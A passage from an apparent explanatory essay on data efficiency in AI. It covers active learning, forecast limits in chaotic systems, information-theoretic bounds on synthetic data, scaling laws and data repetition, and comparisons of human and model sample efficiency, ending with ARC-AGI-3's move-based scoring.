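The examples so far have been random. Experimenters can usually choose theirs, which sometimes saves an enormous amount of data. Suppose a drug becomes toxic above some dose, and researchers want to locate that dose to within 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each experiment tests one dose and shows clearly whether it is toxic.

Suppose researchers want to find a threshold dose between 0 and 1 to within 0.01. If they choose the doses, they can start in the middle and halve the remaining range with each test. Seven tests are enough, because $2^7 = 128$ is more than 100. If the doses are random, at least one test must land within 0.01 of the threshold on a given side. The chance that $m$ tests all miss is $0.99^m$, so the researchers need about 460 tests to be 99 percent sure that one lands there. *Activized Learning* (2011) gives the general rule that,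 for thresholds, $\log_2(m)+1$ chosen examples are as informative as $m$ random ones.

If each test takes six months, the method that needs the fewest tests takes the longest. Its seven tests have to run in sequence, because each result determines the next dose, so they take three and a half years. The 460 random tests can all run at once and finish in six months. As a compromise, the researchers could space 99 doses evenly and test them all together, or test nine doses, find the gap that contains the threshold, and then test nine more inside it.

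| How the researchers choose doses | Tests | Rounds | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random, all at once | about 460 | 1 | 6 months |
| Evenly spaced, all at once | 99 | 1 | 6 months |
| Two rounds of nine | 18 | 2 | 1 year |
| Three rounds of four | 12 | 3 | 18 months |
| One at a time, halving the range | 7 | 7 | 3.5 years |

*Active Learning Polynomial Threshold Functions* (2022) uses the number of rounds to measure how much a learner adapts to earlier results. In the example, waiting an extra year reduces the number of tests from 99 to 12. A single round suits someone with cheap tests and little time, while repeatedly halving the range suits someone with expensive tests and plenty of time. Faster thinking helps little in either case, since working out the next dose takes almost no time.

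Thresholds are also an unusually favourable case. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) notes that researchers have proved such exponential savings only for certain restricted problems. Suppose the drug works only within a range of doses 0.01 wide, at an unknown position. Each failed test rules out only about 1 percent of the possible positions. The researchers can't halve the possibilities until a test succeeds, and finding the range may take dozens of tests, however cleverly they choose them. This is the earlier calculation with $q$ close to 0.01. A good experiment is one whose result the experimenter can't predict, and for some problems no such experiment is available at the start.

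A researcher with relevant background knowledge might be able to design one. If they know from chemistry that the range must lie between 0.4 and 0.5, they need only about ten tests instead of about a hundred.

### Why better measurements buy so little in chaotic systems

For the chaotic systems on Amodei's list of limits, a short formula gives the useful life of a forecast. If an error doubles every $\tau$ days, starts at $e_0$ and makes the forecast useless once it reaches $E$, the forecast lasts for

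$$t = \tau \log_2\frac{E}{e_0}$$

days. Measuring the starting conditions ten times more precisely adds $\tau\log_2 10 \approx 3.3\tau$ days, and measuring them a hundred times more precisely adds only twice that.

Citing the meteorologist Edward Lorenz, *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) says that errors in large-scale weather forecasts take, in theory, at most two days to double. Measurements ten times as precise would then extend the forecast by at most about 6.6 days, and extending it by a month would take instruments more than 30,000 times as precise. More computation can remove errors that come from a crude model of the atmosphere, but it can't make the measurements more precise.

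Lorenz concluded that the limit on forecasts is stricter than the formula implies. Errors in small features of the weather grow faster than errors in large ones, so he expected detailed forecasts to fail after about two weeks even if the initial errors were tiny. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) challenges the two-week figure by adjusting the starting conditions of GraphCast, an AI weather model, to find those that gave the best forecasts. The adjustments still reduced errors more than 30 days ahead.

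The search for the best starting conditions compared each forecast with the weather that followed, which a forecaster doesn't have, so the result isn't a true 30-day forecast. The adjusted conditions also helped a second AI model, Pangu-Weather, but by less, so part of the improvement probably came from cancelling GraphCast's own errors. The two-week limit may turn out to be too pessimistic, but forecasters would still need better measurements of the starting conditions to go beyond it.

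Some things about a chaotic system are predictable. Nobody can forecast whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next year, but old records give a good estimate of how many days it will rain. Intelligence could also help people do without a forecast, for example by helping them design a building that can withstand any likely storm.

### Can computation create information?

The remaining possibility is that a learner could make its own data. A theorem called the data processing inequality seems to rule this out. Let $X$ be the thing a learner wants to know about, $D$ the data it has collected and $Z$ whatever it computes from them. If the learner has no other source of information about $X$, then

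$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;D)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that knowing one quantity saves, on average, in describing the other. Imagine copying a blurred photograph of a number plate. A program can sharpen the copy and even fill in plausible digits, but the sharpened picture contains no more evidence about the real digits than the blurred one did. As *Destruction is a General Strategy to Learn Generation* (2026) explains, processing can create new information, but none of it is about the original source.

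Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply the theorem to models that train on their own output. If each version learns only from text that the previous version wrote, its information about the real task can only stay the same or fall. They saw such a decline in a model that judged whether chatbot replies met users' requirements. They repeatedly retrained it on its own earlier judgements of the same replies, and it became steadily harsher until it rejected nearly everything.

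A loop can improve if something outside the model supplies a signal $S$, such as a program that checks proofs or runs tests on code. The limit then becomes

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;D) + I(X;S \mid D)$$

and the last term is whatever the signal reveals about $X$ beyond the existing data. Random variation in the model's answers gives the checker something to choose from, but adds no information about the task by itself. In an ordinary language model's training, the checker is the part that is hard to replace. A working proof checker can test as many proofs as a computer can produce, but nobody has a program that can check whether a drug slows ageing.

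AlphaZero is the puzzling case because it became superhuman at chess from rules that fit on a page, yet its network takes up megabytes. Under Li and colleagues' account, the scored games would count as an outside signal. But the rules already determine the result of every possible game, so someone with unlimited time could work out perfect play from them without playing at all. In the theorem's sense, AlphaZero's millions of games therefore added nothing to the rules, which is clearly not a useful description of what happened.

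Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, blame the assumption of unlimited time. Classical information theory treats a fact as known if anyone could ever calculate it. They propose a measure for learners with limited computation. Take every program that can assign probabilities to the data $X$ within a time limit $T$, and find the program $P^*$ that minimises

$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{P(X)}\right]$$

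The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the average number of bits needed to describe the data with the program's help. The epiplexity of the data is $|P^*|$, the length of the program that minimizes their sum. It measures how much structure a learner with this time limit can find. The second term for $P^*$ measures what still looks random to that learner. A string of coin tosses has almost no epiplexity, because no program predicts it well. The endless pattern 010101 also has almost none, because a very short program predicts it perfectly.

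Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on cellular automata, rows of cells that switch on or off at each step according to the state of their neighbours. They trained language models to predict, from a row of 64 cells, the row 48 steps later. They used three rules, all of them tiny programs. The models quickly learned rule 15, which produces regular patterns, but made no progress on rule 30, whose output was effectively random for them. On rule 54 they kept improving with more computation, because its patterns include moving shapes whose collisions a model can learn to predict. So computation can create learnable structure, but running a program for a long time doesn't guarantee it.

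The Rule 54 results also showed why the time limit matters. Models without enough computation to simulate every step learned more and more about the moving shapes. Once models that worked through the steps one by one had enough computation, they did better, probably by applying the rule itself, and the measured epiplexity fell abruptly. A learner with unlimited computation needs only the rule, but one with less needs shortcuts, much as a chess player needs openings and tactics that the rules don't spell out.

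Even the order of the data can matter. Finzi and colleagues trained models on the same chess games in two formats, one with the moves before the final position and one with the position first. Working back from the position to the moves is harder, and the models trained that way had higher epiplexity. They solved chess puzzles as well as the others and were clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

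The measure has serious limits. It counts structure whether or not it is useful for a given task, so a model could learn a great deal about cellular automata and nothing about medicine. The easier of its two estimation methods isn't mathematically rigorous, and the rigorous one usually takes 2 to 10 times as long. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) adds that neither provides a signal that takes little compute and could steer a model directly during training. The main theorem on the existence of structured data is also weak. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, it proves that epiplexity can grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the size of the data, which is far less than the experiments suggest for real data.

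For a fixed dataset, Finzi and colleagues also estimate what unlimited growth in computation would buy. If prediction errors fall with more data according to a power law with exponent $\beta$, the structure a model can extract from $\mathcal{D}$ units of text approaches

$$S_\infty = \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\,D_0^{\beta}\,\mathcal{D}^{\,1-\beta}$$

where $D_0$ is a constant for that kind of data. Beyond some point, extra computation adds almost nothing and only more data raises the total. With $\beta = 0.3$, for instance, doubling the data would raise it by about 62 percent. The formula extrapolates from the learning curves of current neural networks, so a better learning method could change it.

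The ceiling would also move if a computer could simulate the processes that produced the data. Finzi and colleagues note that synthetic data could then, in principle, replace all natural data, but they expect the computation required to remain beyond any physical machine. Even with that computation and the laws of physics, simulating a mouse would require measuring the state of a real mouse in enough detail to start the simulation, and computation cannot provide that data.

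## Training experiments that trade computation for data

Researchers can partly measure how much extra computation improves a model when the amount of training text is fixed. They train many small models, varying one factor at a time, and use the pattern in the results to predict how well larger models will perform.

### How researchers measure a scaling law

A language model reads and predicts text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of $e^{-2}$, or about 14 percent. Researchers measure the loss on text that wasn't in the training data, so a model can't lower it by memorising.

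As Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, explain, loss falls along a smooth curve as models and datasets grow. A researcher can fit a formula to many cheap training runs and then forecast the loss of an expensive one before paying for it. Such a formula is called a scaling law. The best-known one comes from DeepMind's *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

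$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens in the training text. $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited resources, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will say next. The second term is the loss from having too small a model, and the third is the loss from having too little text.

Training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens of text takes about $6ND$ arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a larger model and more text. DeepMind's researchers trained over 400 models and concluded that model size and the amount of training text should grow at the same rate. To test this, they trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla performed better than their earlier model Gopher, which used about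 as much compute but was four times larger and was trained on about a quarter as much text.

With the constants that DeepMind published, the formula gives Chinchilla a loss of

$$1.69 + \frac{406.4}{(7\times10^{10})^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{(1.4\times10^{12})^{0.28}} \approx 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163 \approx 1.94$$

With the same training text, an infinitely large model would reach a loss of about 1.85, while a model of the original size trained on unlimited text would reach about 1.77. Adding text therefore seems able to reduce the loss about twice as much as enlarging the model.

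That conclusion depends on incorrect constants in the published formula. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original results from the colours of the dots in a published chart and found that the formula fitted them badly. DeepMind had rounded the constants too much, and its fitting program had stopped too early, as the original researchers later confirmed. The corrected constants are $E = 1.8172$, $A = 482.01$, $B = 2085.43$, $\alpha = 0.3478$ and $\beta = 0.3658$.

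| Constants | Chinchilla | Infinitely large model, same text | Same model, unlimited text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published in 2022 | 1.94 | 1.85 | 1.77 |
| Corrected in 2024 | 1.97 | 1.89 | 1.90 |

With the published constants, doubling the text would lower Chinchilla's loss by 0.029 and doubling the model would lower it by 0.018, so text is the bottleneck. With the corrected constants, either change would lower it by about 0.017, so there is no single bottleneck. Under both versions, a larger model can make up for missing text only up to a point.

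The formula is only a convenient summary of the data. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) finds that it fits worse than standard machine-learning methods and notes that it has no theoretical basis. Bryant (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, points out that it doesn't distinguish between the total number of tokens a model reads and the number of unique tokens, which matters as soon as a developer runs short of text and starts reusing it.

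### Reading the same text again

An epoch is one complete pass through the training text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) compared models trained on the same total number of tokens, some on entirely new text and others on a smaller collection repeated several times. Repeating text for a few epochs worked almost as well as using new text, and four epochs became a common rule of thumb. Further repetition brought worthwhile gains up to about 16 epochs, after which the benefit shrank quickly.

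The paper summarises this with a formula for effective data, the amount of new text that would have been equally useful:

$$D_{\text{eff}} = U\left(1 + R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)\right)$$

$U$ is the number of distinct tokens, $R$ is the number of epochs after the first, and $R^{*}$ sets how quickly repetition loses its value. If $R^{*}$ is 15, four epochs are worth about 3.7 times the original text and sixteen are worth about 10.5 times. With more epochs, the value approaches a limit of 16 times.

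Real models do worse than that, because a model that keeps reading the same text starts to memorise it and gets worse at predicting anything else. This is overfitting. Lovelace and colleagues trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, for up to 16 epochs, and found that the formula missed the damage. In the simplest version of their own law, every repeated token still counts as data, but repetition also adds a penalty:

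$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{\left(U(1+R)\right)^{\beta}} + P\,R\,\frac{N}{U}$$

The penalty grows with the number of extra epochs and with the size of the model relative to its text. Beyond some point, another epoch does more harm than good, and the developer would do better to use the compute to train a larger model for fewer epochs.

Lovelace and colleagues tested this advice against the older laws. They trained the model that each law recommended for 500 million tokens and a fixed amount of compute. They then compared the models' perplexity, which is $e^{L}$ and can be read as the number of equally likely options for the next token.

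| Law | Parameters | Epochs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, counting repeats as new text | 700 million | 10 | 20.4 |
| Effective data, 2023 | 950 million | 7 | 19.3 |
| Effective data with a penalty, 2026 | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.7 |

Repetition can work better at a later stage of training. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned a pretrained model with 7 billion parameters on worked examples of step-by-step reasoning. With the same number of training updates, the model scored higher on mathematics and science tests after many passes over 200 examples than after one pass over a much larger set. It had probably acquired most of the necessary knowledge during pretraining, so it only had to learn a way of working from the examples. If so, the result is a poor guide to teaching a model something entirely new.

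### Plenty of computation, fixed text

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) ask what developers should do when they have far more compute than text. They cite estimates that the supply of web text grows by 3 percent a year while pretraining compute quadruples each year. If both trends lasted ten years, compute would grow about a millionfold and text by about a third.

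In one experiment, researchers limited themselves to 200 million tokens of training data. With ordinary methods, extra compute soon stopped helping. Repeating the data too many times made the models worse, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The lowest loss the researchers could reach with these methods was about 3.75.

Two old techniques changed this. One is weight decay, which shrinks a model's parameters during training and so reduces memorisation. The largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount. With that setting, larger models were always better, and Kim and colleagues extrapolated the trend to a limit of 3.43 for the loss of an infinitely large model. The other technique is an ensemble, a group of separately trained models whose predictions are averaged. Each member seems to learn different patterns from the same text. An ensemble of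 three models with 300 million parameters each had a lower loss than that limit.

They extrapolate to a loss of 3.17 for an ensemble of infinitely many, infinitely large models. Ordinary training would need 5.17 times as much text to match that loss. Nobody can train such an ensemble, so the figure for their best real one is more reliable. That ensemble had five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, and ordinary training would need 3.75 times as much text to match it.

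Saving data this way takes far more computation. If each of the five models read the text 16 times, as the team's rule of thumb implies, training them took about $1.3\times10^{20}$ operations. A Chinchilla-style run, training a 10-million-parameter model for one epoch on 200 million tokens, would take less than a ten-thousandth of that. Running the ensemble would also take a lot of computation, but a single small model can learn from its output. A model with 300 million parameters trained this way kept 83 percent of the improvement from an ensemble eight times its size.

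Kim and colleagues report a larger saving in mathematics, 17.5-fold. They trained an existing 3-billion-parameter model further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6 percent on three tests, while a single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2 percent. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the 73-billion-token model used someone else's training settings. Changing one of those settings, the batch size, raised the score of a single model trained on 4 billion tokens from 30.6 to 34.5 percent.

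Diffusion language models can also trade computation for data. They learn to fill in tokens hidden throughout a passage, while ordinary models learn to predict the next token. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) found that diffusion models overtake ordinary ones when given enough compute and repeated text. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes most of the advantage to hiding tokens, which makes each pass over a text slightly different. Ordinary models did as well or better when their training included similar random disturbances and weight decay. The data saving therefore seems to come from preventing memorisation, and developers can get it without switching to a new kind of model.

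A developer can also use more computation on each token. A looped model runs text through the same layers several times before making a prediction. *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) found that looped models with 1 billion parameters needed less text to reach a given quality. They needed so much less that total training compute also fell, at least for models trained on far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends.

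### Do the savings last as models grow?

All these experiments are tiny by commercial standards. Kim and colleagues' largest dataset for training from scratch had 1.6 billion tokens, about a thousandth as many as Chinchilla's. They found similar savings at every size from 200 million tokens up, and their fitted curves suggest the savings would continue with larger datasets. Lovelace and colleagues say they can't confirm their law at the scale of leading models.

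There is also direct evidence that some savings shrink. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters and compared two ways of stretching a collection of text, repeating it and paraphrasing it. In their law, either method has a ceiling, the most that unlimited use of it could ever be worth, measured in extra copies of new text:

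$$R^{*} = K\left(\frac{D}{N}\right)^{\rho} N^{\sigma}$$

For repetition, their estimates are $\ln K = 10.93$, $\rho = -0.42$ and $\sigma = -0.41$. Both exponents are negative, so the ceiling falls as the model grows and as it has more text per parameter. For a model with 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio used for Chinchilla, their constants give these ceilings:

| Parameters | Repetition | Paraphrasing |
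|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 14 copies | 35 copies |
| 600 million | 4 copies | 0.7 copies |
| 7 billion (extrapolated) | 1.5 copies | 0.03 copies |
| 70 billion (extrapolated) | 0.6 copies | 0.001 copies |

If the last row is right, a developer training a model the size of Chinchilla could repeat the training text forever and gain no more than from 60 percent more new text. Companies often train the models they deploy on much more text per parameter, which lowers this limit further. A hundred times more text per parameter would reduce the value of repetition to about a seventh.

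The extrapolated rows are uncertain because the largest model in the experiments was less than a hundredth the size of Chinchilla. The paraphrasing column is especially doubtful, since a model with 1.7 billion parameters wrote all the paraphrases, and a more capable model might produce text that is useful to larger models. Qin and colleagues also didn't test ensembles, which accounted for much of the saving that Kim and colleagues found. Still, a developer planning a very large model shouldn't count on the savings that small models have shown.

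### Text written by models

Paraphrased text is one form of synthetic data. Qin and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which rewriting web pages in a more structured style made pretraining about three times faster. In other experiments they cite, a mixture with about 30 percent rewritten text made it five to ten times faster. These speedups don't show how much human text a developer can do without.

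Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, measured that more directly. They again started with 200 million tokens of web text and trained models with 300 million parameters. A separate model, with 8 billion parameters, rewrote each page up to 32 times in the style of an encyclopedia article. Adding these versions to the training data helped as much as having 1.48 times as much real text, and the benefit had almost levelled off by the 32nd version.

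Joining all the versions of a page into one long document raised the figure to 1.64. A third method, which split each page into pieces and inserted reasoning leading from one to the next, raised it to 1.80. Putting the original page last in the joined documents helped slightly. The team suspects that this is the effect seen with chess games in a different order, where a model learns more from predicting in the harder direction.

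The model that did the rewriting was trained on far more than 200 million tokens. Information from that training could have entered the new versions, in which case part of the saving comes from text outside the experiment. Kim and colleagues argue that this doesn't explain all of the saving, but they lacked the resources to train a capable rewriting model from scratch on the same 200 million tokens. A developer who has already used all the available text would have no model trained on more text to do the rewriting.

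Kim and colleagues also ran a stricter test in 2025. A model with 300 million parameters wrote new text, and a fresh model of the same size learned from a mixture of that text and the original 200 million tokens. The second model clearly outperformed the first. The data processing inequality allows this because it limits the information in the text, and the first model hadn't extracted all of that information. Kim and colleagues favour the explanation that the second model in effect combines two different readings of the same text, as an ensemble does.

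Keeping the original text in the mixture was crucial. Other researchers have found that models trained on model output can get steadily worse, a problem called model collapse. Forethought notes that purely synthetic data often does worse than mixtures that keep some human text. The chatbot judge that learned to reject nearly everything went wrong in the same way, because nothing from outside corrected its mistakes.

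### How much past progress came from better data?

For years, developers have needed less and less compute to reach a given level of ability. People usually call this trend algorithmic progress, and many forecasts of a software intelligence explosion extend it. If much of the progress came from better training text, those forecasts depend on training text continuing to improve.

The usual way of measuring algorithmic progress can't separate the two. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives the standard model as

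$$C = A \cdot T$$

where $C$ is an index of capability, $T$ is training compute and $A$ is whatever explains the rest. A cleverer design raises $A$, and so does a cleaner collection of text. The research institute Epoch AI therefore calls "algorithmic progress" a bit of a misnomer in *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) argues from experience in the field that better data accounts for most of the recent gains. He lists a few real improvements in design but considers most of them minor. The main exceptions are RL on problems with checkable answers and an extra training stage between pretraining and the final adjustments, and both depend heavily on good data. This is an expert's impression, and he doesn't measure how much of the gains came from data and how much from design.

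Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes an experiment that compared the effects of newer training data and newer training recipes. The team collected a published training recipe and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on combinations of them. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. Replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text improved the models as much as a 12-fold increase in compute would have. Replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 one was equivalent to a 3.7-fold increase.

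The team also measured the two changes together and found a gain of 1.57 times a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Multiplying the two separate factors would give 44, so the improvements apparently overlap. Counting the better text first leaves a factor of about 1.25 for the recipe, while counting the recipe first leaves about 4 for the text. Data accounts for more of the gain either way, but the percentage assigned to each depends on the order.

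The experiment probably exaggerates the importance of data for leading models. Careful selection helps a small model a lot because it has little capacity to spare for poor material, while a large model can still benefit from plenty of mediocre text. The podcast's team also thinks new designs helped mainly by making very large training runs possible. An experiment with small models doesn't measure that benefit, because it doesn't include the large runs that would have broken down in 2019.

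The distinction between better data and better algorithms is partly a matter of words. Most of the text collections in the experiment are selections from the same archive of web pages. What improved was the programs that choose among the pages, and those programs are algorithms. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research observed that many of these improvements look like something automated researchers could find by testing. They could train small models on different selections and keep whichever worked best. If so, progress could become much faster once AI does the research, even though data was important in the past. But selection can't continue forever, because a developer who keeps only the best part of a fixed archive eventually has too little text left.

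### Gains that appear only at large scale

Some improvements help large models much more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), from the research group MIT FutureTech, tested many of the past decade's innovations. Most saved a little compute, by the same factor at every scale, and together these saved less than a factor of ten. Two changes that save more as compute grows account for most of the progress. These were the move to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the Chinchilla rule for balancing a model's size against the amount of text it is trained on. The total saving is a factor of tens of thousands for the developers with the most compute, and far smaller for small developers.

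This result is compatible with the podcast's because the podcast's comparison could not show the effect of either big change. Its earliest recipe was already a transformer, and the team gave every model the best balance of size and training text.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) fitted formulas to the results of published models and judged that the share of compute an innovation saves barely changes with scale. The main estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) assumes that this share is the same at every scale, though the paper discusses the alternative. The MIT result comes from controlled experiments, which are better at separating the effects of different innovations, but its figures for the largest models are extrapolations.

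If the MIT researchers are right, better software could be a weak substitute for more chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates this with an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough training compute to use them. One can write this as

$$C = \min(A, T)$$

which makes algorithms and compute complements, like planes and pilots. A brilliant new algorithm would then add nothing until somebody built more computers. The truth is probably somewhere between this and $C = A \cdot T$. Forethought suggests that algorithmic progress might be half as fast if training compute stayed constant, which could be enough to prevent a software intelligence explosion from accelerating. The MIT researchers add that a developer may need large amounts of compute even to discover which innovations work at scale.

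### When will the text run out?

Estimates of when developers will have used all public human text are uncertain. The forum post *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, which introduces Millidge's essay of the same title, mentions 2028 to 2031 in passing. The date depends on how much low-quality text developers include and how much text they use per model parameter.

It's easier to estimate how long a given saving would postpone the shortage. Under the Chinchilla rule, four times the compute requires twice the text. If compute quadruples every year and the supply of text grows by 3 percent a year, the ratio of text needed to text available grows by a factor of about 1.94 a year. The 3.75-fold saving from a real ensemble would then postpone the shortage by two years, and the extrapolated 5.17-fold saving by about two and a half. The best result from synthetic documents, a factor of 1.80,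 would add less than one more year, even if much larger models saved as much.

Each of these methods postpones the data shortage once, so to keep up with growing compute, a developer would have to find another equally large saving in data every few years. Otherwise, the developer could accept slower improvement from pretraining and look for gains elsewhere. Developers have already started looking elsewhere, since many of the gains of the past two years came from RL, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast.

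## How much data people and AI models need to learn

If AI models learned from as little data as people do, developers would worry much less about running out of text. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or some 200 million by adulthood. Leading language models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which he calls close to a million-fold difference.

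At 2,000 words an hour for 15 hours a day, a person would reach 200 million words by about age 18 and about 900 million by age 80, so the 200 million figure covers only childhood. Patel's "million-fold" gap therefore requires a model trained on about 200 trillion tokens, near the top of his range. Meta reported about 15 trillion tokens for its Llama 3.1 models and up to 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout. Using 20 trillion would make the gap 100,000-fold, which is easier to defend.

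Even that number doesn't strictly measure sample efficiency, because the two learners end up with different skills. A leading model can discuss kidney disease, draft a contract in Portuguese and debug a program, while hardly any 18-year-old can do all three. Some of the extra text gives the model this breadth, but nobody knows how much.

### Evolution and the senses

People who find the comparison unfair often point out that evolution trained our ancestors for hundreds of millions of years. Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold the result of that training. Its three billion letters carry two bits each, or about 750 megabytes, while a leading model's parameters take up terabytes. Patel puts the genome at 3 gigabytes, which understates his case. He thinks evolution found good settings and goals for a learning process that each child still has to go through.

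The genome can't contain anything like a trained network, but a little well-chosen information can replace a lot of data. In the learning-theory bound on how many examples are sufficient, each extra bit of prior information favouring the right hypothesis lowers the number by $\ln 2/\varepsilon$, or 69 at an error rate of 1 percent. A million such bits, about one six-thousandth of the genome, would lower it by 69 million. Brains don't learn by that idealised method, so this calculation doesn't estimate what evolution contributed, but it does show that the size of the genome can't settle the question.

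Patel's count also leaves out everything a child sees, hears and touches, which Patel estimates at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. Adding 100 billion tokens shrinks the gap from 100,000-fold to 200-fold. Measured in bits, a person can even take in more data than a model. If one eye sends the brain about 10 million bits a second, an estimate based on measurements of guinea-pig retinas, it sends about $3.5\times10^{15}$ bits over 18 years of waking hours. A model's 20 trillion training tokens, stored at 16 bits each, come to about a tenth of that. Most of the visual data is redundant, though, because one moment looks much like the next.

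People born blind are a better test than either count, because they miss most of this data. Patel says that blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else. He cites no study, but Helen Keller's life fits the claim. She lost her sight and hearing at 19 months, and later earned a university degree and wrote books. The volume of sensory data therefore can't be what makes people quick learners. Some physical experience may still be necessary, since Keller could touch things and move around, and her teacher taught her words by spelling them into her hand.

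Patel also claims, less convincingly, that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words. Sign languages are full languages, and a deaf child in a signing family might take in as much language as a hearing child.

### Would a much larger model need less data?

Larger models need less text to reach a given loss, and the brain is very large. Patel compares its 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, with roughly 5 trillion parameters in a leading model. If one synapse is equivalent to one parameter, which is a guess, the brain is 20 times larger.

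The Chinchilla scaling law gives an idea of what that is worth. When a developer divides a fixed amount of compute as well as possible between size and text, the loss from limited size, $A/N^{\alpha}$, equals $\beta/\alpha$ times the loss from limited text, $B/D^{\beta}$. An infinitely large model has no loss from limited size. It can therefore reach the same total loss with a smaller amount of text, $D'$, where

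$$\frac{B}{D'^{\beta}} = \left(1+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)\frac{B}{D^{\beta}} \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{D}{D'} = \left(1+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The saving is 8.5-fold with DeepMind's published constants and 7.1-fold with the corrected ones. Patel puts it at about tenfold, which slightly favors the objection. A model 20 times larger, about the size of the brain by his count, would still need roughly a quarter of the text. Almost all of the gap between models and people would remain, and Patel concludes that people are "on a different scaling curve altogether".

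That conclusion is right for models trained in the standard way, but the law describes only one family of training methods. Kim and colleagues' ensembles already saved more data than a larger model could at the same small scale. Loss is also an imperfect measure of skill. People are bad at guessing the exact next word of a web page, yet they learn new jobs, and a small drop in a model's loss might come with a large improvement in how quickly it learns new tasks.

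### The next skill

Neither evolution nor childhood explains why a model that has finished pretraining needs so much data for its next skill. Patel points out that an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language. AI companies employ hundreds of experts for each skill to write sample answers, explain their reasoning and draft marking schemes. Some job advertisements seek specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files. During RL, a model may then attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times, while a student might try a textbook problem once or twice.

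This is the best evidence in the essay, because both learners have already had a general education. However, it shows how many attempts developers choose to use, which may be far more than the minimum needed. A company with plenty of chips has little reason to limit the number of attempts.

In-context learning is more like an adult learning from a manual. A pretrained model can read the documentation for an unfamiliar software library and start using it in the same session, needing about as much material as a programmer would. The programmer still knows the library a month later, but the model's parameters haven't changed, so it has to read the documentation again in the next session unless software has saved its notes.

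The last objection is that the gap is real but doesn't matter, because a company trains a model once and can then run any number of copies. Patel agrees that this makes very inefficient training profitable. Suppose it costs $100 million to teach a model one skill. If customers use the skill in a billion sessions, training adds ten cents to the cost of each session, but if they use it in only a thousand, it adds $100,000. Sharing the cost works for common tasks such as bookkeeping, but not for work that is specific to one company or changes every few weeks. It also doesn't help when the necessary data don't exist.

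Patel thinks even software engineering involves many unfamiliar problems, and he would bet on more demand for human engineers in 2028 than in 2026. He says the AI companies plan to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers work on sample efficiency.

### Counting moves in unfamiliar games

François Chollet has long argued that intelligence means nearly the same thing as sample efficiency. In 2019, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), he proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skills, rather than by how well it performs a task it has already practised. Under this definition, a chess program that needed 44 million games to become a strong player is a slow learner.

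The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, built ARC-AGI-3 to measure learning of this kind. It is a set of small games on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. The player has a few keys and sometimes a pointer, and gets no instructions, not even about how to win. The designers left out words, numbers and cultural symbols so players would need only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered a game for inclusion only if at least two of them finished it. The foundation's statement that humans can solve all the games therefore doesn't mean that a typical person would.

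Only moves count towards the score. A model can calculate for as long as it likes between them, so the test measures how much experience the model needed and ignores how much computation it used. The score for a level is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

where $a$ is the number of moves the model took and $h$ is roughly the median for people who completed the level. A model that takes 100 moves where people take 10 scores 1 percent. Later levels carry more weight, and in a five-level game the fifth counts five times as much as the first. A model that matched people on the first three levels and then got stuck would score $(1+2+3)/15$, or 40 percent.

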